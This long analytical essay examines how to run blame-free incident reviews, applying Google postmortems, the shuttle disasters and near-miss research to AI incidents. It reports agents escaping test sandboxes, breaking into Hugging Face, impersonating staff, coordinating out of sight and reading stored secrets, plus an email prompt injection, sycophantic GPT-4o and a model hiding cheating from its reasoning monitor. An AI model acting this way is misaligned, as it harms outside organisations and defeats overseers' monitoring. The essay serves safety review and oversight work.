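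Another reviewer might start from the fact that nobody caught the wrong setting. That happened because the colleague who checked launches had moved to a product release, which needed more people because leaders had promised a date before anyone estimated the work. This reviewer would conclude that the company plans its releases badly. Both chains of answers are true, but they lead to different conclusions because the reviewers answered the first "why" differently. A reviewer will probably choose the answer that fits what they already suspect or what they can change. The number five is also arbitrary, since one more "why" might have led from the engineers to their managers.

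In *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017), the patient-safety researcher Alan Card similarly objected that the method forces people down a single causal path and wrongly assumes that the most distant cause is the best place to intervene. A safer default, a working dummy shop, a block on payment pages or a check by a second person would each have prevented the thirty-one orders, so it makes little sense to call the lack of any one of them the root cause. At each step, reviewers can ask what else had to be true for the event to happen, and follow each answer.

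The method is quick, gets people past "the engineer made a mistake", and may be enough for a small fault with one obvious repair. A branching analysis can produce thirty contributing conditions and leave nobody sure what to fix first. Google's chapters use both "contributing root cause(s)" and the singular "the root cause", but its standard example of a postmortem, which Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces in a talk, lists several conditions under "root causes". In that invented case, a search service for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes because exceptionally heavy traffic combines with a fault that uses up resources whenever certain searches fail.

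The real incident in Google's workbook also required a combination of faults. Google was retiring one rack of machines, and its automation erased their disks but then failed at a later step, so staff ran the process again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty. Because of a bug, the software treated the empty list as meaning every machine, and within minutes it had erased the disks of all machines of that type around the world. The process had no adequate speed limit to stop this. Users noticed little, because the main data centres took over during the two days needed to reinstall everything. The bad version of the review blames a single engineer, refers to "careless ignorance" and proposes to "make humans less error-prone", while the good version describes gaps in the design.

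### Corrective actions and circulation

Each finding should lead to a corrective action with one named owner, a priority and an end state that someone can verify. "Show the shop's address on the launch screen and require a click to confirm it, by 1 March" meets this last requirement, but "Improve the launch screen" does not, because nobody can say when it is finished. Google files its actions in the same system as its software bugs, so it can see which are still open. It also wants some actions to prevent a recurrence, rather than only limit the damage. A similar incident happened three years after the disks were erased, but Google says the earlier repairs had made it much smaller. A review can meet all of these formal requirements and still choose weak repairs, since some kinds of repair are far stronger than others.

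A group of senior engineers then checks the draft. They ask whether the team saved the important data, estimated the impact fully, investigated the causes deeply enough and planned suitable repairs. Afterwards, Google shares the document as widely as is useful, without any information that could identify a customer. Its internal library holds thousands of postmortems going back to 2009. Employees discuss old ones in reading clubs, and new engineers re-enact the incidents with the person who led the original response present. Sharing a postmortem widely would have helped the invented company, where two engineers had already spotted the dangerous setting but a third had no way of learning about it from them.

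Leaders play a visible part in blame-free reviews. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes despite thorough testing. The engineer had undone the change at once. Colleagues awarded the engineer two small bonuses, and the audience, which included both founders, applauded. This sends a good signal, though it is harder to applaud someone whose agent kept shopping for forty minutes than someone who recovered so quickly. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages, but neither chapter gives figures, so the claim rests on the judgement of experienced practitioners.

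### What changes when the failure involves a model

Reviewers of an AI incident need to save the exact version of the model. A product name is not enough, because OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year without changing its name. Reviewers also need the system prompt, the user's request, the settings that control randomness, and the agent's available tools and permissions. The transcript should include everything the agent read, because the cause may not appear in the user's request. Ezell and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which researchers hid malicious instructions in an email and used them to extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

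Even a company that keeps its transcripts can fail to find the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August only because it was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR itself used AI assistants to study the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the assistants repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Reviewers will need such tools when there are many thousands of transcripts, but they should check a random sample by hand, including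 some that the tool marked as harmless.

Next, the reviewer reruns the case more than once, because a failure that happens only some of the time may not recur on a single rerun. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two security challenges in July 2026, according to a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. If each instance came from a different attempt, the rate was about 16%. At that rate, a reviewer would need 18 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, compared with roughly 600 for an agent that fails once in 200 runs.

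Reviewers need many more runs to find out whether a condition made a difference. Suppose the rate falls from 16% to 8% when the prompt includes a sentence forbidding contact with outside systems. By a standard statistical calculation, reviewers would need about 260 runs of each version of the prompt for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. They also have to run these tests in a copy of the original environment, since they cannot send an agent back to a real website to see if it attacks again. This can be expensive, and METR (2026) estimates that its Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models.

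Such comparisons help trace the behaviour to its source. If the new version of a model misbehaves but the previous version does not with the same prompt and tools, the cause is probably in the training. If both versions misbehave until someone changes the prompt or removes a tool, reviewers should look more closely at how the company deployed the model. They should also ask why testing did not catch the problem. They can rerun the original tests on the faulty model, and if it passes them all, the company needs different tests.

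Effects are harder to trace when an update combines several changes. To separate the effects of three changes, a thorough reviewer would have to train and compare eight versions of the model. With ten changes, the number rises to 1,024 (2 to the power of 10). No company will train that many versions for a routine review, so some explanations of a model's behaviour will remain probable at best.

### OpenAI's review of the sycophantic update

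OpenAI faced this problem with the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

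OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Willison (2025) criticised the first as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

| | Account of 29 April | Account of 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in training | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, together weakened the main reward signal |
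| Test results | Not mentioned | Automated tests and a trial with users looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Doubts before launch | Not mentioned | Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Decision to launch | Not mentioned | OpenAI put the user trial above the testers' doubts, which it now calls the wrong decision |
| Changes | Better training, more testing by users, more evaluations and more choice of personality | Problems with behaviour can now block a launch, and testers' impressions count for more |

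A reader of the first account could reasonably have concluded that the training was at fault and that better training would solve the problem. The second account, published three days later, also described the decisions people had made. The delay was short, and OpenAI may have wanted to tell users quickly that it had withdrawn the update. But the testers had voiced their unease before the launch, so at least some people at OpenAI knew about that unease when the first account came out.

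The second account explains how the model was trained. Developers show the model a prompt, score its responses with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

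Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the new model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also ran safety tests that could stop a release, but these dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model.

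The user trial was probably a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn those ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, the same preference would distort both the training and the trial. OpenAI says its trials lacked the right signals for detecting sycophancy, but it does not explicitly make this connection.

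Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the expert testers did not explicitly flag it in hands-on testing either, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to choose between encouraging numbers and a vague feeling that something was off. A blame-free review should provide this kind of explanation because it shows how reasonable people could have made the decision. It also makes it more obvious that the fix is a test for sycophancy, which the decision-makers would still have lacked if they had only been told to be more careful.

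OpenAI changed several rules in response. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the user trial looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model earlier, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

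These rules address the decision that failed, but they don't settle how serious a tester's doubt must be to stop a launch. Experienced testers could probably find something slightly off in most updates. OpenAI would release very little if every such doubt stopped a launch, but the rules would change nothing if managers could simply dismiss them. One possible solution is to require someone to turn each doubt into a specific test before the launch. If a tester says "it feels off", for instance, the test might compare how often the old and new models agree with a false statement.

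OpenAI's account blames nobody by name and uses "we" throughout. This protects the testers and whoever approved the launch, but it also hides how senior the decision-maker was, how many testers had doubts and whether a deadline affected the decision. OpenAI could have described the decision-maker's role without naming them. The public version also gives no owners or deadlines for the changes, although internal documents might.

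### How evaluators' reports treat individuals

Companies that test AI models have also had to explain their own incidents. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* is an account by the affected organisation, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation, which tests whether models behave as intended. Agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they did not access any private data. Epoch's summary names the company but not anyone there who might have made a mistake.

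This is sensible for an organisation in Epoch's position. The owner of a website can normally see the requests that reach it, but not the agents' instructions or who was supposed to monitor them. The organisation that ran the agents has to explain those, and may have to write about people their colleagues can easily identify.

Suppose that oversight of an evaluation lapsed while the responsible manager was on medical leave. It would be most useful to write that only one person had the authority to stop a run and that the company had not appointed a deputy, because the company can fix those problems. Writing "the manager was absent" would make an illness sound like a failing, and writing only "oversight lapsed" would give nobody anything to repair. Readers do not need to know why the manager was away, and the reviewer should show the manager the passage before publishing it. The reviewer should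 also ask who decided to continue the evaluation without cover, because someone more senior was probably responsible for that decision.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* handles a smaller mistake in a similar way. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had built an exercise in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. The fictional company's name turned out to match a real web domain. Irregular attributes the choice of name to its engineering team without naming a person, and explains that it typically checks such names beforehand, so readers learn which safeguard failed. A fuller review would also examine whether anything in the process prevented an exercise from starting before someone had checked the name.

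### Blaming the model

Reports about AI agents often blame the model itself. In March 2026 an agent at Meta gave an employee inaccurate technical advice, and for about two hours some staff could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Landymore's headline, *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, blames the agent, but the article explains that an engineer had used it to analyse a colleague's question. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, also calls the agent "rogue" and adds that it acted without approval. A reviewer should ask why the agent was able to act without approval.

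Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that calling AI agents "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures important issues. Human decisions played a large part in the incidents of 2026. The Record reports that a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. OpenAI described a similar case with Irregular as a misconfiguration. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. Saying "the AI went rogue" leaves out these decisions and makes a preventable error sound unavoidable.

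Others think an explanation based only on human error leaves out too much. In the Anthropic cases, the prompt set no limits on which systems the model could enter, and the model treated real systems as part of the exercise. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* emphasises that the model continued after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. A company that only closed the internet connection would still have a model that tends to carry on in such situations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report on the hack quotes essentially none of the models' or the employees' reasoning. Without both, readers cannot judge why the employees' decisions or the models' actions seemed appropriate at the time.

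AISI's *Incident Report* explains the permissive conditions under which it tests models, and CyberScoop quotes AISI's admission that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. AISI also said that the models had acted in new and possibly deceptive ways, to an extent it had not anticipated. Its figures support both explanations. Most of the 122 attempts apparently involved no unsanctioned action, so the permissive conditions made the behaviour possible but not inevitable.

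Reviewers can test how much the model and its environment each contributed by running a different model in the same environment, and the same model in a stricter one. If several models misbehave in the original environment, its design is probably a large part of the problem. If one model misbehaves far more often than the others, or keeps trying to get out of the stricter environment, its training needs attention too. The answer can differ between incidents. The law firm Lowenstein warns that three of the 2026 incidents had materially different causes, and that treating them as one problem will lead to the wrong remedy.

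Reviewers have no reason to extend Google's assumption of good intentions to models, and a model will not resign or stop reporting mistakes because a review was unfair. But punishing a model can still destroy evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training for writing down plans to cheat on its tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A company that retrains a model after an incident should therefore avoid penalising what the model wrote in its reasoning, because doing so could teach it to leave out what the next reviewer needs to see.

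## Why early warnings are missed

Reviewers often find that somebody noticed a problem before it caused an incident. Two engineers at the invented company had spotted the dangerous setting, and some of OpenAI's testers felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off. Sometimes nobody passes such warnings on. They can also reach the right people and have no effect, because those people have seen the same sign before and nothing bad came of it. In a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance.

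### Challenger and Columbia

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas in. Under the original design, the gas should never have damaged the rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had burned away part of one.

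The engineers worked out how much of a ring could burn away before a joint leaked, found that the damage was well below that amount, and accepted the risk. When more damage appeared in 1984, they had an earlier case to compare it with, so it looked less alarming. In January 1985, after the coldest launch to date, they found that soot had got past a main ring. That spring, a main ring in another joint failed to seal, and gas damaged the backup ring as well. In response, NASA formally restricted launches, but the manager responsible waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

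Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it, officially accepted the risk and launched. Each safe return then became evidence for accepting the risk again. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Over five years the working standard changed from "no damage" to "damage within known limits" without any single step looking like a gamble.

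Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because one ring had burned only a third of the way through. Feynman argued that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage was a sign of a design flaw and could not count as a margin of safety.

A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttles had returned safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would have been about 38% (0.96^24).

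On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C). NASA managers pointed out that rings had been damaged on warm days too. The engineers' evidence covered only the seven flights with damage, and somebody who saw only those could reasonably have doubted that temperature mattered. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

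Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers about half an hour later and approved the launch. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but now those urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe.

Several people could still have stopped the flight. Thiokol's managers could have kept to their first recommendation not to launch, since a senior NASA engineer had said he would not launch against the company's advice. The NASA managers on the call could have told their superiors about the dispute. According to the commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the joints' recent history of problems.

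Vaughan's account is charitable to the managers, but some of the engineers who had opposed the launch judged them much more harshly. Normalisation explains well why people came to tolerate burned rings over five years, but it seems to explain less well why four managers reversed their own engineers' advice in half an hour, when a customer was plainly unhappy with that advice.

NASA lost another shuttle in a similar way. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage let in hot gas when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which consulted Vaughan, found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures, although the design rules did not allow it. Because shuttles had returned safely despite losing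 foam, NASA had begun to see the problem mostly as a matter of repairs between flights.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a large piece of foam dented part of a booster. Managers asked for an analysis but did not classify the event as one that required an answer before the next launch. They later moved the deadline to 6 February 2003, after Columbia was due to land.

During the flight, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, which military equipment might have provided. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because nobody had established a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers therefore had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. The manager in charge of the mission could have asked for the pictures anyway. The board thought that a rescue by another shuttle, though very risky, might have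 been possible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, published experiments in 2008 on how people respond to near misses. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article they wrote with Peter Madsen, describes the experiments for managers. In one, business students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft who, under time pressure, had skipped a peer review and had not looked into a possible design flaw.

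Everyone read about the same decisions, but the outcome differed across three versions. In the first, the craft worked. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could keep sending data because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck saved the mission as when nothing went wrong, and lower when the mission failed, so they apparently gave the manager credit for luck.

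In another experiment, participants had to decide for themselves whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover. They learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on carried a 38% risk of losing the rover (0.95 × 0.40). Half of them also learned that the rover had already driven through several storms unharmed. About 75% of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

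Both groups said they knew the risk was 40%, so the escapes seem to have made people more comfortable with the same risk. Sensible learning could explain part of the difference if some drivers doubted the official figure. Three escapes would give them some reason to lower it, because a rover would survive three storms 73% of the time if the risk in each were 10%, but only 22% of the time if it were 40%. The rover was simulated, and people may be more careful with a real one, though NASA's record with foam gives reason to doubt it.

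Near misses can also make people more cautious. In later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, people took more care after reading that a disaster had almost happened. Those who read about an escape with no sign of how close the disaster had come took less. The wording of a near-miss report may therefore matter. "The engineer corrected a setting before launch" describes a success, while "The agent would have bought from a real shop if the engineer had not happened to reread the file" describes the same event but reminds readers that the next engineer might not reread it.

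### The Hugging Face incident as an organisational failure

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, shared information without permission and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, lets readers trace the warnings but leaves out much about the people who received them.

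| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use an unofficial message board, and saw forbidden internet access | That team; OpenAI has not published whom it told |
| 27 June | An automated alert led responders to a hacking test and the message board; they advised that the test could continue | On-call responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and opened a security incident | Responders and the leaders in charge of incident response |
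| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed hacking tests on the rebuilt service; agents were back on the internet by 8 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew of the renewed access |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Both companies knew of the attack, but OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible |
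| 19 July | Another alert led responders to the tests, and they began to stop them | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and the two companies compared their findings | Both companies knew that the cases were connected |

OpenAI has said only that one team saw the activity in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company "knew" at that point. For a decision-maker to learn of the activity, the team would have had to treat it as a safety problem rather than an odd experimental result, and to know whom to tell. That person would also have needed authority over other teams' tests.

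On 27 June the on-call responders knew more. They had found the message board and knew which test the activity came from. But an alert about hacking is much easier to explain away when it comes from a test of hacking, just as foam damage worried NASA less once it was familiar. If the responders had also known about the late-May observation, they could have seen that the behaviour was recurring. That would have required someone to link the two reports and bring in a specialist in model behaviour as well as one in security. OpenAI has not explained why the responders thought the test could continue, which is a serious gap of the kind Mowshowitz complained about.

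Leaders heard about the problem on 5 July, but only as a security incident. Staff took the damaged service offline, removed exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the board or of how much the communication between agents mattered, although its responders had found the board eight days earlier. They repaired the weakness in the software and allowed the tests to resume two days later. To learn more, they would have had to ask why the agents were attacking the service and whether any research team had seen anything similar.

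Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. To discover its own part in the attack, OpenAI would have had to search its records for contact between its agents and Hugging Face. Agents in other OpenAI experiments had used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, so anyone who knew about that would have had a reason to look. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

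Most of these warnings never reached the people who could have acted on them, but another reportedly went directly to senior executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed the executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say no further safeguards followed.

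An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article. The warning was fairly specific, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors for the models' reasoning did not run on the tests in question. Ignoring a general warning about monitoring would be easier to excuse, because executives probably receive many that lead to nothing, and any of them can seem prophetic after an accident. Better ways to pass information upwards would not have helped here, because executives had already received the warning. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies answer safety objections in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. Executives would then at least have to record why they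 thought the existing monitoring was enough.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already included a section on detecting and triaging critical safety incidents. After the Hugging Face incident, the company promised more precise rules. It is developing severity levels that specify how staff must respond and which behaviour they must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must take part, and who has the right to pause a test, isolate a system, notify others or approve a restart.

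At OpenAI, severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

The events of 19 July are a good test of the 30-minute rule. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. If the alert had counted as severe and staff had paused the tests after half an hour, the agents would probably not have read the secrets. But responders only later connected the alert with the hacking tests, so they would not have known which activity to pause. OpenAI is building tools that can find and stop tests by type, which might help.

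The rule would have been less certain to work on 27 June. The responders investigated and found a correct explanation for the alert. Under a strict reading, the test should still have stopped, because agents were doing something they should not have done and the alert was therefore not a false positive. But a tired responder might easily close an alert once its source is known, especially if the source is a test in which hacking is expected. The rule would be clearer if "false positive" meant that the activity had not happened or that somebody had approved it in advance. Knowing which test caused an alert would then not be enough to call it a false positive.

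OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, but then resumed the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. That restart was a bigger problem than slow stopping, so the promised rule on who may approve a restart could matter more than the 30-minute limit. The rule would need to specify what that person must know first, because someone with clear authority but an incomplete explanation would probably have approved the same restart. The new severity levels, had they been in place, should have required escalation of the late-May observation, since unauthorised coordination and internet access both crossed a boundary. A research team would still have had to recognise the behaviour and report it.

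OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, estimates that the company's current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and they might do worse on an incident that nobody has studied yet. The page would also have helped only if the responders had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, they had an alert and decided not to stop the test.

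Hindsight makes all these decisions look easier than they were. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) both describe signs that OpenAI missed, but these are easy to spot once you know the outcome. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its blog post that they "should have".

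A reviewer can't judge the responders fairly without knowing how many similar alerts they had received that summer and how many were harmless. OpenAI has not published this, and the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, were asked to look only at 7 to 13 July. Without figures for the harmless alerts, a reader is in much the same position as the managers who saw only the shuttle flights with damaged rings. If the responders had seen 200 such alerts and all the others were harmless, their decision was understandable, though it may still have been wrong, but it is much harder to defend if they had seen only three.

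False alarms are also the main drawback of the new rules. In an invented example, a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, so it raises about 109 alerts a day, of which 100 are false. If each false alert takes one person half an hour, they take up 50 hours of staff time a day. If staff can't dismiss an alert in time, they also have to interrupt an experiment.

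If a pause costs $50,000 and a serious incident costs $5 million, pausing is still worthwhile whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds 1%. In this example the chance is about 8%, even before anyone investigates. But responders would see about eleven false alarms for every real one, and could soon come to expect the next alert to be false too. Dismissing alerts after 29 minutes could then become routine under the rule, which would be another case of the normalisation of deviance.

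A company can reduce this danger by improving the monitor, sending minor alerts to a slower queue and occasionally staging a dangerous run to see if anyone stops it. It also has to protect people who pause experiments. Colleagues will notice when a responder interrupts an expensive experiment unnecessarily, but they will rarely notice when one lets a risky experiment continue and no harm results. The responder who took the risk may even look good, as the spacecraft manager did. A promise not to punish honest mistakes should therefore explicitly cover unnecessary pauses.

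There is little evidence yet of how well OpenAI's rules work. On 16 September, the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months afterwards. These incidents suggest that the earlier arrangements had missed more than one serious case, but they do not show that the new rules failed, because they probably began before the August changes.

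Faster alerts can bring a warning to leaders sooner, but leaders must still decide what to do with it. In September OpenAI acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident", in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. Leaders had reportedly known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

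### Is AI development as a whole normalising deviance?

Barkett and colleagues compare AI development with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find the same four mechanisms in each. Competition makes safety work look like a delay. People treat earlier successes as proof of safety, so when a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, the next one becomes easier to release. The division of work keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them. Independent oversight weakens or, in AI, has barely begun, since companies largely write and run the tests that determine whether they may release their own models.

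If Barkett and colleagues are right, a company could complete every safety procedure and still be heading for an accident, because the drift happens inside the procedures. NASA, for example, reviewed the rings before every flight. The researchers therefore want each new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety, not just a clean record from earlier models, and developers to need positive evidence before moving to the next stage of a release.

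The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its argument. Complete evidence of normalisation usually becomes available only after a disaster, so for now the paper can show only that AI development is consistent with it. Safety researchers have left AI companies and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could also happen while an organisation is learning under difficult conditions. People in AI also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. The comparison also partly blurs the different incentives of companies and governments.

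The choice of cases is another problem. All three ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. Many organisations have presumably tolerated a strange reading for years because it really was harmless, and such cases rarely get written about. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry it covered, but researchers who set out to study normalisation tend to choose places where they expect to find it.

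Deviance is also harder to define in AI. NASA had a rule that gas should not damage the rings, and engineers could measure the damage. There is no agreed limit on how often an AI agent may probe its surroundings or cheat on a task. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse, because current practice becomes the standard by default. They may be right, but the lack of an agreed limit also makes their claim hard to disprove, since a critic cannot point to a standard that companies have kept.

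The Hugging Face incident supports them only in part. OpenAI did have clear limits. The agents in these tests were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, and staff who saw them do so let the work continue. But the warnings stretched over about six weeks, not five years, and as far as anyone outside can tell they reached different people, who had little time to get used to them. The incident looks more like scattered information, with perhaps some normalisation on 27 June, when hacking-like behaviour in a hacking test may have seemed unremarkable.

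OpenAI's response also seems to count against the broad claim. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. An organisation that had come to see such behaviour as normal would be unlikely to do that. But NASA also stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years after Challenger and redesigned the joints. It still lost Columbia seventeen years after the Challenger accident, because it had grown used to a different kind of damage.

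Barkett and colleagues propose that researchers distinguish learning from drift by collecting every revision of the companies' safety policies and comparing the dates with other events. Changes that follow new information about safety and make the limits stricter or better supported would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitors' moves and loosen the limits would suggest drift. The comparison would be messy because a rival's release can itself contain new information about safety. A company could do a simpler check on its own records by counting how often it has renewed the same exception without new evidence that the exception is safe. Such a count would have shown NASA's repeated waivers for the booster joints months before Challenger's last flight.

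## Turning findings into lasting changes

Suppose the invented company's review of the web-shop orders is excellent. It explains why the launch made sense to the engineer and lists the confusing setting, the broken dummy shop, the open network and the missing checker. Six months later, the setting still has the same name. The network team agreed to block payment pages but hasn't done so, because it had a product release to support and the reviewer had no authority over it. The company has completed only one action, which was to add a paragraph to the guide to running tests. Engineers hired since then may not have read it.

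The US National Patient Safety Foundation's guidance on reviewing medical incidents, *RCA2* (2015), added "actions" to the usual name, root cause analysis, to stress that a review should lead to action. The foundation warns that a review "may be pointless" if nobody carries out the actions or measures whether they worked.

### Weak, intermediate and strong actions

The foundation ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs drew up the ranking in 2001, modelling it on one that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

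| Strength | Examples from hospitals | In the invented web-shop case |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warning labels, alarms, a second person looking over a calculation | A bold line in the guide, a training session for the engineer |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, extra staff, storing similar-looking drugs apart | A launch checklist, settings with clearly different names |
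| Stronger | Connectors that fit only the right tube, one model of pump throughout the hospital, fewer steps | A network that stops every test agent from reaching a real payment page |

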